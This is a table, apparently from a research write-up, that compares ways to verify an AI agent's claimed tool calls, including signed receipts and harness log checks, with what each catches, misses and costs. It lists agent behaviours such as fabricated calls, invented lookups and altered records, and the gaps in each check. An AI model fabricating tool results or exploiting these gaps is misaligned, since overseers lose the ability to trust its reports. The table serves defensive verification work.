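| Repeating the call | Wrong values from tools whose data is stable | Correct guesses, and errors that the tool repeats | Another call, and sometimes a saved copy of the data |
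| Comparing data before and after | Changes that never happened, and unrequested ones | Invented lookups | Database access and saved copies |
| Authorship check in the harness log | Results with no matching call | Calls that ran but did nothing | Storage of full, labelled logs |
| Receipt signed by the harness | Fabricated calls and altered records | Faulty tool data, and false records from whoever holds the key | About 12 ms per response for Basu; about 85 ms per call for Zhou |
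| Receipt tied to a claim | Genuine evidence attached to the wrong claim | Evidence that doesn't support the claim | Under 1 ms for the integrity check, but about 17 seconds to rerun the work |
| Receipt signed by the service | Records forged by the agent or its operator | Withheld receipts and dishonest services | About 0.45 ms per call for Figuera, plus the service's cooperation |
| Looking for the outside effect | Missing payments, messages and files | Invented lookups, and invented contents in a file that exists | Access to outside accounts, and time for effects to appear |
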